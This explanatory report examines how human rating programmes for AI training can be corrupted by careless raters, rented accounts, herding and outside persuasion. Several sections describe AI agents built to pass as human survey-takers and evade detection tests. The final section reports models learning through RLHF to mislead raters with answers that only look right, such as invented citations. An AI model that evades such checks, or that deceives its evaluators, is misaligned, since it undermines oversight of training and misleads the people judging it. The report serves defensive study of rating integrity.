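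An interested party has the most to gain from raters who have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues describe research in which people hold a mixture of considerations about a political topic and answer based on whichever comes to mind. A manufacturer may not need to change what anyone believes about tap water, because a run of alarming posts in the week of the rating could make contamination the first thing a rater thinks of.

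### Taking a baseline

A programme should start measuring attention before a contested topic enters the queue, so that it has a baseline for later ratings. If a hundred raters each see 20 repeated pairs, the resulting 2,000 repeats are enough to estimate the pool's consistency to within about two percentage points. Twenty repeats would estimate one rater's consistency only to within about 17 points. The programme can therefore use the baseline to judge working conditions, but it is a poor basis for dismissing individual raters.

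To measure attention, the programme shows raters the same pair again after a week or more, when they are less likely to remember it. Some of these pairs have one plainly better answer. Suppose a rater reads carefully a fraction *a* of the time, always chooses the better answer when reading, and otherwise picks at random. The chance of making the same choice twice is then (1 + *a*²) / 2. If raters repeat their choice on 82% of these clear pairs, they read carefully about 80% of the time (*a* = 0.8). The formula fails if raters remember the pair or always miss the same point. Repeated choices also don't rule out persuasion, because a swayed rater will repeat a swayed choice.

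A rater who always clicks on the left is perfectly consistent when repeated comparisons keep the answers in the same order. Reversing the order in half the repeats exposes the habit, because that rater then picks a different answer in every reversed repeat. If the order is random, the chosen answer should be on the left half the time across the whole pool. This measure misses any shortcut that does not depend on position, such as picking the longer answer.

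**The programme can insert pairs that differ only in a cue.** It takes one answer and writes a second version with the same advice that is longer, sounds more confident, or adds that "leading specialists agree". Any consistent preference between the two comes from the cue. In a harder version, based on the Missouri design, the programme attaches the cue to the worse of two answers. If 85% of raters choose the better answer when neither has the cue, and 70% do when the worse one has it, the cue has changed 15% of choices. That figure can stand in for d when an interested party can add the cue to answers. The test covers only the cues the programme includes. Some raters may also have a good reason to prefer a confident tone, so the programme should specify in the guide beforehand whether tone counts.

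The programme can record **reading time**, but it needs its own standard for comparison. It can set one by timing a small group of raters who have no time limit and know they will have to discuss each pair of answers afterwards. If they typically take three minutes and the rest of the pool takes 40 seconds, few in the pool are reading both answers. However, a long time may mean only that the rater left the page open, and a specialist may judge a familiar question quickly and well.

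The baseline should also include attention checks, to test for raters who are not reading at all. A failure rate from one platform is a poor guide to another, because it depends on how hard the check is, how the platform screens people and how often they have seen similar checks. A programme that uses several vendors should give the same checks to every vendor's raters, at the start and end of shifts. A perfect score does not prove that a human read the material, since AI agents can pass such checks.

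Careless ratings, like the poisoned labels described earlier, may barely lower a reward model's accuracy. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels at random in a public dataset, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The swaps did far more damage on the pairs that were hardest for the model to separate than on the easiest, and a tired rater is also most likely to guess on close pairs.

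### Setting pay, time limits and workload

The programme should base the time limit on the slower raters in the unhurried group. If it uses the average instead, many careful raters will exceed the limit on ordinary items, and nearly all will on long ones. Paying for the time a task takes, up to a generous maximum, removes the penalty for reading to the end. The programme should also pay for skipped tasks and record them. If raters skip the longest pairs, the remaining ratings come disproportionately from those who did not mind rushing.

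A programme can test whether higher pay makes raters read more closely by randomly assigning them to different pay rates and limits for two weeks and comparing their results on repeats and cue pairs. If raters chose for themselves, those who picked the slower, better-paid work might already be more careful. To set the length of a shift, the programme can compare raters' consistency on clear pairs in the first hour with each later hour, and end the shift where consistency begins to fall. The pairs should be equally difficult across hours, because a run of hard items late in the day would look like fatigue.

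If money is short, it should go to the contested topics. Spending another five minutes on each of the 600 water-filter comparisons in the earlier example would take 50 hours, or $750 in wages at the survey's median rate. The programme should then run the cue pairs again. If the cue still moves 15% of choices when raters have plenty of time, haste was not the main cause, and the programme should next examine the guide and whether the raters know enough about the subject.

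## Checking that raters are who they say they are

Better pay and longer time limits help only if the person the vendor hired does the rating. A majority vote also depends on each account belonging to a different person. Suppose five accounts judge each water-filter comparison, and an honest rater picks the manufacturer's answer with probability 0.3. If all five raters are honest and independent, the manufacturer wins 16% of the comparisons, as before. If it controls one account, it needs two of the other four raters to agree and wins 35%. With two accounts, it needs only one of the remaining three and wins 66%. With three accounts, it wins every comparison.

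Accounts that rate honestly on everything except water filters might even end up among the vendor's most trusted.

### Duplicate, bought and rented accounts

The crudest way to fake identities is for one person to register several times under different names. A programme can look for accounts that share a device, a network address or a payment destination, though two honest raters in one household may share all three. Accounts bought or rented from real people leave fewer traces, and they are openly for sale.

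Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* joined Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade accounts for Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, and for similar platforms. The market exists because these platforms pay according to where a worker lives. Someone in Kenya can earn more through a Canadian account, so the account's owner passes the identity check, the person in Kenya does the work, and they split the wage. One worker said the Canadian owner of the account he used gave him 50%. To appear to be in the right country, workers use a residential proxy, which routes their traffic through a home internet connection there. Platforms find these proxies harder to spot than commercial VPNs, whose addresses are well known.

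One man in the groups said he prepared ten false accounts a day. Another, who managed a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Whoever instructs such a team can decide how 40 apparent strangers vote. Location fraud also makes honest ratings misleading. A developer that wants Spanish raters' views on a disputed Spanish law may get the views of people who have never lived in Spain.

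These claims come from people with something to sell. The reporters paid one seller $100, he demanded another $50, and they never received an account. The workers they met wanted wages rather than influence over a model. Outlier told them that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. Still, Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters alerted it.

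The asking price would not stop an interested party. As calculated earlier, controlling two raters in seven turns a 30% vote into a tie. In a pool of 100 raters, that takes 29 accounts, or about $2,000 at the seller's first quote of $70 each. Getting those accounts assigned to the right project and keeping them there would be harder.

### AI agents that pass as people

With AI agents, the manufacturer would not need 29 people to work the accounts. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a survey-taking agent with OpenAI's o4-mini model and about 500 words of instructions. Each time it takes a survey, the agent gets a persona with an age, education, income and home state, and it keeps a record of its earlier answers so that later ones fit. It pauses for a plausible reading time, moves the mouse as a person would, and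 makes and corrects typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks.

Westwood also tried questions designed to detect AI. One told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. Another kind, the reverse shibboleth, asks for something that AI does easily and most people cannot do, so a good answer indicates an AI. When asked for the capitals of the US states, the agent got 95.5% right when posing as a postgraduate and 30% right when posing as someone who had not finished high school. Its overall score of 74.8% was still unrealistically high. The agent could also follow instructions to bias a poll, and it would be just as easy to instruct it to favour water filters.

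Westwood showed what an agent can do, but not how many agents are answering surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific and led by its employee Andrew Gordon. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that was probably not human, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Gordon's team used Prolific's own detector, which had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people.

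Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and has not let outsiders test the detector. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, so it is weaker evidence about newcomers. In response to the wider alarm, Gordon pointed out that the flagged responses were poor, whereas chatbots outperformed humans on nearly every measure. He suspects that old-fashioned scripts produced the flagged responses. His explanation is plausible as far as ordinary agents are concerned, since the detector caught all of them in its trial, but the trial did not include an agent built by someone determined to evade it.

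### Testing the tests on known humans

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 tests for AI into one survey and gave it to several kinds of AI agent, people on seven online platforms, and 211 people who took it in person. An earlier audit by Westwood and Frederick covered one platform and relied on typing speed and pasting to detect AI.

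The in-person group showed which tests were useless because people failed them. More than 16% of these verified humans failed some of the 12. Other tests caught almost nobody, human or AI. That left five that fewer than 2% of the humans failed and more than 40% of simply instructed commercial agents did:

- **Typing.** The test flags text that arrives unusually fast, in too even a rhythm, with too few keystrokes or through pasting that does not look human.
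- **A reverse shibboleth in several parts.**
- **Two hidden instructions.** Transparent text, which people cannot see but software can read, asks for an unlikely response. One version asks for a particular choice and the other for particular text.
- **reCAPTCHA v3**, a standard tool that scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks.

The table shows how many respondents failed the typing test, the most effective of the five tests, and how many failed at least one test.

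| Source | Respondents | Failed typing test | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

The failures in the last column may include humans as well as AI agents. People at home may paste text or look up answers, which they are unlikely to do in front of a research assistant, and Prolific's failure rate was not reliably different from the in-person rate. If online humans failed as rarely as the in-person group and every agent failed, agents would make up about 4% of the Prolific sample, 18% of the Qualtrics sample and 40% of the MTurk sample. The first assumption probably makes these estimates too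 high, and the second may make them too low. Gordon's team counted only probable AI text, which may explain much of the gap between the two studies. MTurk was by far the worst platform in both. It stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

The suspect responses also changed a result. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Removing those who failed from the MTurk sample lowered its average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer reliably different from the in-person group's average. Nobody had organised a campaign on the question, but people who use AI to complete surveys may well approve of it.

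All the fully automated commercial agents failed at least one test. Independent experts who hadn't seen the survey built six agents to avoid detection, and these also failed at least one test each. Agents with a person helping did better, and OpenAI's Atlas got through a third of the time, though a flaw in the survey's design may have helped it. Another designer, who knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent that always passed the four tests it tried to evade. The designer left reCAPTCHA alone to avoid breaking terms of use. This agent took 22.5 minutes, against 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

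The typing test doesn't work on raters who only click on the better answer, so a rating programme would have to ask them for a short written reason as well. Wu's experiment suggests that such a reason is poor evidence of careful reading, but it can still help to show that a person typed it.

### Who would pay $6.23 to earn a dollar

Zhang and colleagues take the cost as a sign that agents this good are unlikely to be common. That holds for someone who wants the fee, but an interested party would accept losing money to influence the result.

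In the earlier example, the manufacturer needed to change 120 of 600 filter comparisons to reach a tie. Its agents would have to rate about 171 of them, because 30% would have gone its way regardless. At $6.23 each, that comes to less than $1,100. But the manufacturer probably cannot choose which comparisons its agents receive. If the programme assigns all 100,000 at random, the agents must rate more than 28,000 to receive those 171, and would lose about $150,000 even after being paid a dollar for each. Random assignment makes the attack far more expensive, perhaps enough to deter a small firm, though not a government. However, a comparison may cost an agent less than a whole survey, and Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) write in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that the cost of running agents has been falling rapidly.

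Secrecy about the tests may be the better barrier, since every expert who did not know them failed. An interested party could learn something about them by opening one account and working honestly for a month, or by paying a former employee of the vendor. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep changing their tests. Tchernichovski and Jacoby object that science depends on shared methods and that every published list of telltale signs shows agent-builders what to hide. This is less of a problem for a commercial programme, which can keep its tests secret. It would still need an in-person trial of each new test to find out how many honest people the test wrongly flags.

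### Raters who ask a chatbot

*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (Anders, Buder and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between AI agents that take over the task and people who use a chatbot for help. In the second case, the right person is at the keyboard and passes every identity check. A rater who has five minutes to compare two essay-length answers on water chemistry has an obvious reason to paste both into a chatbot and ask which is better.

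Many raters may then report one model's opinion. If 34% of raters follow a chatbot that favours the filter, and 30% of the others choose it anyway, the manufacturer's share of the vote rises from 30% to about 54%. As with coordinated persuasion, a larger panel would not correct this. The effect would be weaker if raters used different chatbots or worded their questions differently, but the developer would still be paying human rates for an AI's judgment.

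Most current estimates of how often crowd workers use AI come from written tasks. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written responses, as had 60% of those with more than five years' experience. These figures don't measure how many workers used AI. For that, the paper cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of workers relied on language models to produce text, and a later study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. Raters who only click on one of two answers could consult a chatbot at a quite different rate.

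Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that contributors submitted large amounts of spam to a Scale AI programme for training Google's models in 2023 and 2024. The spam included "GPT-generated thought processes", and many of the people who sent it were still paid.

Blocking copy and paste, showing the task as an image and telling workers not to use AI can all reduce AI use, but Velutharambath and colleagues report that none eliminates it. Warnings may even give workers the idea. Anders and colleagues point out that restrictions on pasting can shut out people who use assistive technology, and blind raters' screen readers can't read a task shown as an image. AI-text detectors are too unreliable to justify dismissing anyone.

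A programme can give raters fewer reasons to ask a chatbot by paying them for reading time and for tasks they skip. It can also name sources where they may check facts. If raters can report using a chatbot without losing pay, the programme has a chance to set those ratings aside. Peer prediction, which scores raters by how informative their answers are about other raters' answers, is another possible check on ratings copied from AI.

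### What each check costs raters

No single check stops every kind of impostor, and the stricter ones demand a good deal from honest people.

| Check | Most useful against | How it fails | Cost to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted pool | New fake accounts | A trusted rater rents out the account | Screening work, often unpaid, and a barrier to newcomers |
| Identity documents | One person using many invented names | The real owner shows the document and someone else works | A company holds their papers, and people without papers cannot join |
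| Repeated face scans | Rented accounts | The owner stays on hand for the scan, or someone fakes the video | Interruptions and loss of biometric data |
| Device and typing data | Clusters of accounts and simple agents | Separate devices, or agents built to imitate typing | Constant monitoring and false accusations |
| In-person panel | Agents and absent owners | Small numbers, and people can still be swayed | Travel and fixed hours |

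A document check at sign-up cannot detect a rented account, because the document is genuine. The platform has to check again during the work, and such repeated checks are now in dispute in Europe.

On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* puts the workforce of Scale AI's Outlier platform at more than 900,000. Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026) reports that the complaints accuse Outlier of breaking EU data protection law by tracking workers with advertising and analytics tools, putting them through repeated biometric checks by the verification company Persona, and ignoring their requests for their own data. The French complaint alleges that one tool logged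 cursor movements and keyboard input, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent. It also said its tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and ensure accurate pay. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when they became public.

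*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Outlier's published policies allow it to keep verification data for up to two years after a contributor's last contact. On some projects it captures the worker's screen about once a minute, including any visible private messages, and normally deletes the images after seven days. Workers can be suspended or have pay withheld after an automated detection, in severe cases after a single capture. They may refuse the monitoring, but then cannot do paid sessions on those projects. The monitoring notice gives Scale's "legitimate interests" as the legal basis, rather than consent, which weakens the company's public emphasis on agreement.

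Advertising trackers would be a poor idea on a rating page even if regulators found them lawful. They can reveal to an advertising company who the raters are, which an outside persuader would otherwise struggle to learn. The complaints do not allege that anyone has used the data to target raters.

Strict verification can also change whose opinions the programme collects. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry to be among the most likely to refuse biometric checks. If the disputed law concerns immigration, losing those raters could bias the ratings even without a persuasion campaign.

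A programme can limit the harm by keeping the heaviest checks for contested topics. Anders and colleagues recommend collecting as little behavioural data as possible and, ideally, analysing it on the spot without storing it. At the 2.4% rate for verified humans, one round of the five tests would wrongly flag 240 people in an honest pool of 10,000. A person should therefore check each flagged rater again, and the rater should continue to be paid in the meantime.

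In-person panels are too expensive for most rating work, but a small one can show whether the online pool needs closer inspection. The programme gives both groups the same contested comparisons. With 400 independent ratings from each group, the difference between their vote shares has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If the filter's share of the vote is 20 points higher online, and the two groups are similar in age, region and knowledge of the subject, the programme has good reason to recheck the accounts behind those votes.

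## Isolating raters from one another and from outside campaigns

Raters who can see one another's choices may copy them instead of judging independently, so five verified people may supply fewer than five independent opinions. An interested party can exploit this copying, known as herding, by planting an early opinion for the rest to follow. A programme can reduce herding by controlling what appears on raters' screens, but it has much less control over what they read, watch and hear after work.

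### What visible opinions do to a group

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could hear, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

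In all eight worlds, the hits took a larger share of the downloads than they did in the group that chose independently. The hits also differed from world to world. Songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly and those it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Both effects grew when the researchers ran the experiment again with the songs sorted by popularity.

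People can be swayed by each other's answers even when they are paid to be accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and earned more the closer they came to the truth. They answered each question alone and then gave four more estimates. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. Seeing other people's answers pulled the estimates together and made the students more confident, but did not significantly improve the group's collective estimate. The effects were milder on easier questions and among students who were surer of their answers.

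An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use shows how this could mislead a manager:

average individual error = error of the group's average + diversity

Error here is the squared distance from the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. If diversity falls while the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall too. The members then look more accurate and agree more, although the group's answer is no better.

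Other researchers dispute how much social influence harms accuracy. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier work in which people's estimates improved after they saw statistics or arguments from others. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people. They concluded that the outcome depends on how centralised the group's network is and how the first estimates are distributed. Sharing answers may help an honest group, but it also gives more weight to a planted answer.

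In a 2013 experiment on a news site, Lev Muchnik, Sean Taylor and Sinan Aral randomly gave some of 101,281 comments an artificial up-vote or down-vote over five months and left the others alone. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the next viewer was 32% more likely to vote for a comment with a planted up-vote, and its average rating ended up 25% higher. Planted down-votes drew more down-votes, but other users outweighed these by voting the comments back up. The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), Taylor adds that the planted votes drew more people into voting, but that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

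A similar effect would matter a good deal in a panel of five. In the earlier example, a manufacturer that controls one account wins 35% of the water-filter comparisons. If the other four raters see that account's vote first and become 32% more likely to agree with it, each one's chance of picking the manufacturer's answer rises from 30% to about 40%, and the manufacturer wins 52%. Paid raters may react less than visitors to a news site, who can vote on a whim or not at all, but hiding the first vote takes almost no money or effort.

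In *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers inverted the popularity figures for songs in an online music market and showed the result to 12,207 participants. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not stay inverted.

### Why conference reviewers did not follow the first speaker

Reviewers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, were harder to sway. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,544 borderline papers and 2,797 reviewers. Reviewers first wrote their own reviews and scored each paper from 1 to 6, then discussed it online without seeing one another's names. The organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for a random half or so of the papers, and the least favourable reviewer to open it for the rest.

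The requests did change who spoke first. The most favourable reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. The first group had slightly fewer acceptances, 21% against 25%, though it should have had more if reviewers followed the first speaker. The difference could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances to 1 point more. Because the requests changed the opener in only about 44% of discussions, a favourable opener could still have raised a paper's chance of acceptance by about two points.

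Expertise may explain the difference from the earlier experiments. ICML reviewers knew the field, whereas Lorenz and colleagues chose questions that their students probably could not answer exactly. Acerbi (2016), in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, suggests that people may copy others less when they already know the subject or when a poor choice is costly, but presents this as a question for research.

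The reviewers had also committed themselves in writing, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Zurich students gave a private answer first and still converged. *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds* (2022), by Navajas, Armand and colleagues, reports a similar result. In the study, 650 students without art training wrote down private price estimates for eight paintings. Groups of five then discussed four of the paintings and tried to agree on a price, after which everyone could revise their own estimates. The estimates converged and confidence rose. Groups whose estimates had started further apart converged more.

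Speaking first gave ICML reviewers no extra influence, most likely because they could read one another's reviews before the discussion, so the opening message told them little new. Reviewers did still influence one another. In both groups the spread of scores narrowed by about 0.2 points, and whoever spoke first moved towards the average instead of pulling others away from it. The trial is good evidence that speaking first gives no extra influence when everyone's opinion is already known, but it does not justify letting raters see other people's choices before making their own.

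### How far an outsider can move someone

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one conversation with a persuader can shift someone's opinion. Paid online participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved them than a chat about something unrelated did.

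| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made only about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

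In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because people using a chatbot don't have to sit through its arguments.

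These figures can serve as *d*, the average shift in the earlier estimate of changed labels. In that example, the manufacturer needed 120 more votes to tie across 600 comparisons about filters. If changes in opinion carried over fully into ratings, an open conversation with every rater would change about 126 judgments, just enough for a tie, while eight weeks of covert argument would change six.

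The results of both experiments probably don't carry over fully to raters. The experiments asked people for their own views, whereas a rater applies a guide, and a rater who has come to believe in filters can still mark answer B down for failing to explain the risk. The belief is most likely to matter when two answers are otherwise close. But raters resemble Hackenburg's participants more than most voters do, since raters and participants are both paid to read text on a screen. An interested party that knew the raters' names could invite them to a paid "study" and get its 14 minutes with them.

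Persuasion fades over time, but this also gives raters only limited protection. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A small rating contract may last only six weeks, though, so an interested party that knew the schedule could talk to raters just before the work began.

### Keeping judgments separate

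The programme should hide other people's ratings, and anything that reveals them, such as totals, rankings and comments, until a rater has submitted their own. Feedback such as "most raters disagreed with you" also reveals the majority's choice and teaches the rater to guess it next time. It is better to refer to the guide, for example by explaining that answer B lost marks because it didn't state what was wrong with the water. A supervisor who checks ratings should judge each pair of answers before seeing the rater's choice, or they may simply repeat it.

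Some discussion among raters is useful because a colleague can point out something a rater missed, such as that the water filter in one answer removes chlorine but not lead. The programme should lock each rater's first judgment before discussion starts and store any revised judgment separately, with the reason for the change. Training should normally use the first judgment. If the discussion uncovers a factual mistake, new raters can judge the pair with the correction attached, which shows whether the fact or the group's influence changed the original raters' minds.

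Stelmakh and colleagues cite studies in which discussion increased agreement within panels but not between panels that had discussed the same submission, and often reduced it between them. In one of these studies, the panels diverged largely because they had discussed how strictly to score. Raters who settle such questions among themselves can therefore create a local standard that the developer doesn't know about.

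Random assignment limits how many relevant comparisons an interested party's supporters can judge. Suppose 100 raters judge 1,000 comparisons each, and five of them support the manufacturer. If software assigns the work at random, those five will get about 30 of the 600 filter comparisons. If raters choose their own work, the five could take all 600, at 120 each, and rate other subjects faultlessly the rest of the time.

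At OpenAI, according to Cox, contractors select a task from a dashboard and see the user's prompt only after they click. Hiding the prompt until then helps, but a rater who can abandon tasks freely can keep clicking until a question about water appears. A programme should pay for skipped tasks, but it also needs to look for raters who skip almost everything except one subject. If a topic needs specialists, the programme can still assign items at random among those who qualify. This protects less if the specialists all trained or used to work in the relevant industry.

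### Keeping interested parties away from raters

A message has to reach people before it can persuade them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) account for this when they compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They follow an older theory that separates receiving a message from accepting it. Concealing raters makes them harder to find, so a campaign's messages are less likely to reach them.

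Suppose a platform has 10,000 workers, 100 of whom rate answers for the developer. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their ordinary online persuaders £12 an hour. At that rate, 14 minutes of a worker's time costs £2.80. If the manufacturer has the raters' names, reaching 50 of them costs £140. Without the names, it would have to pay about 5,000 workers chosen at random to reach 50 raters, which would cost £14,000. A large firm could still afford that, but thousands of invitations to talk about water filters are much easier to notice than 50.

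The programme can conceal raters' identities by giving them pseudonyms in shared workspaces, keeping payment records apart from records of who rated what, and asking raters not to name the project on public profiles. It should also keep contested topics out of recruitment advertisements. These steps do little against vendor staff, who can look up raters' names, so the programme should restrict and log access to those names.

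Concealing the client is harder to justify. If raters don't know which company's model they are training, an outsider who meets one learns less. But the developer's influence over raters is acceptable partly because they know whose instructions they are following. Some raters, if they knew the client, might also refuse the work or judge its instructions more sceptically. A reasonable compromise is to tell raters the client's name before they accept the work, under a confidentiality agreement that covers the project but leaves them free to discuss their pay and conditions.

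Confidential rating materials tend to leak. Cox obtained instruction guides, Slack channels and details of the rating system used at OpenAI, and published an appeal for more reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic to get in touch. Journalists have good reasons to examine such material, and the public learned from Cox's investigation that people were reading users' chats. A programme should assume that its guide will become public and write one that will still work when it does. It could publish the general rules from the start so that outsiders can criticise them. It should give more protection to test items, the rating schedule and the list of upcoming topics, because an interested party could use them to decide when to act and what to argue.

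The programme should also require raters to disclose any approach that offers money, gifts or information in connection with the subjects they rate. Reporting has to be easy, paid and free of penalties, or raters will keep quiet to protect their jobs. The rule should not cover union membership, political activity or ordinary news reading. Disclosure works best against bribes and direct approaches, since a rater who has only seen a run of alarming posts has nobody to report.

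Warning raters about persuasion is a weak substitute for isolating them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), participants discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued against it. Telling them beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and their belief still fell by about nine points on average. The effect was much weaker when the AI didn't use facts and counterarguments. This is partly reassuring, since people should accept good evidence even from someone who wants to persuade them. But Hackenburg's participants found false claims about as convincing as true ones, so a programme can't rely on warned raters to tell good evidence from bad. It would do better to give them time to check claims against a reliable source.

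### What isolated raters lose

Raters who cannot talk to one another have to interpret unclear rules alone, and two who understand "helpful" differently may never find out. The resulting noise favours no party, but it wastes ratings, and careful raters may lose their jobs when their scores differ from everyone else's.

Isolated raters also find it harder to organise. A rater working alone may blame themselves for missing an unworkable time target, while raters who talk to one another can recognise that the target is bad and ask the vendor to change it. US federal labour law protects employees who discuss pay and conditions with colleagues, but not independent contractors, so a contractor may have no legal protection if a platform bans such discussions.

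Banning raters from talking to one another would also weaken security. Raters are often the first to see when an outsider approaches them, and one who receives a strange offer may dismiss it until several colleagues mention the same thing. A ban wouldn't stop the conversations either. Workers already use Facebook and WhatsApp groups, including some that trade accounts. An interested party can join these groups under any name, and the programme can't answer even simple questions about the guide there.

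Limiting what raters discuss is better than stopping them from talking. They should be free to discuss pay, deadlines, software and the meaning of the rules at any time, and to meet without managers present. They should not discuss an item until everyone assigned to it has submitted a rating. The developer should answer questions about the rules in writing for the whole pool, so that no group develops its own interpretation. These answers can use invented examples to avoid revealing how most raters judged a real pair.

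Some risk remains, because a persuasive rater could use a forum about pay to spread a message about tap water, and a moderator may not notice. But the experiments on visible opinions mostly concern people who saw others' answers to the same question they were answering. They give little reason to think that talking about deadlines corrupts judgments about filters, and the harm from silencing raters is much more certain.

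### Campaigns aimed at everyone

All these measures depend on an interested party having to find the raters or get into their workspace, and a campaign aimed at the whole population does neither. A manufacturer that advertises filters on television to sell them also reaches raters, and any effect on the model costs it nothing extra. Raters who can't see one another's votes will still have seen the same advertisements. Random assignment then spreads the swayed raters evenly across the comparisons, and replacements hired from the same public will include more swayed raters.

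So far there is little sign that AI has made such campaigns much more powerful. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong results from studies have not appeared outside them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that AI's ability to persuade may be harder to turn into real influence than it looks. The one-point effect that Velez and colleagues found fits this view, and their covert chatbot is a fair imitation of a widely used AI system with a slant.

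Outside campaigns are still worth watching. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that US campaigns are experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. An eight-week trial also can't measure how years of state media affect people's views of a disputed law. Such a campaign may have shaped raters' opinions long before they were hired.

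When public opinion is almost evenly split, a shift of one percentage point can change a large panel's verdict, and isolating the panel's members from one another won't reverse that. Comparing their ratings with those from another region, or with ratings collected before the campaign began, can reveal that opinion has shifted, but not whether the public was misled or learned something. If the campaign is about tap water, the developer can check its claims against test results. If it is about a disputed law, raters from abroad may have escaped the campaign only because they know nothing about the law.

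## Protecting raters from persuasive answers

Raters have to read the model's answers, so the model can sway them however well a programme isolates them. This can happen even if the model has no aim to persuade, because training on approval strengthens whatever wins approval, including answers that only look right.

### Why looking right can pay

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves of it, and how highly it scores with an automatic stand-in for such raters, usually a reward model. Training optimizes only the score. If raters trust answers that cite a study and rarely look the study up, the reward model will score citations highly whether the studies are real or invented, and the language model will produce more citations.

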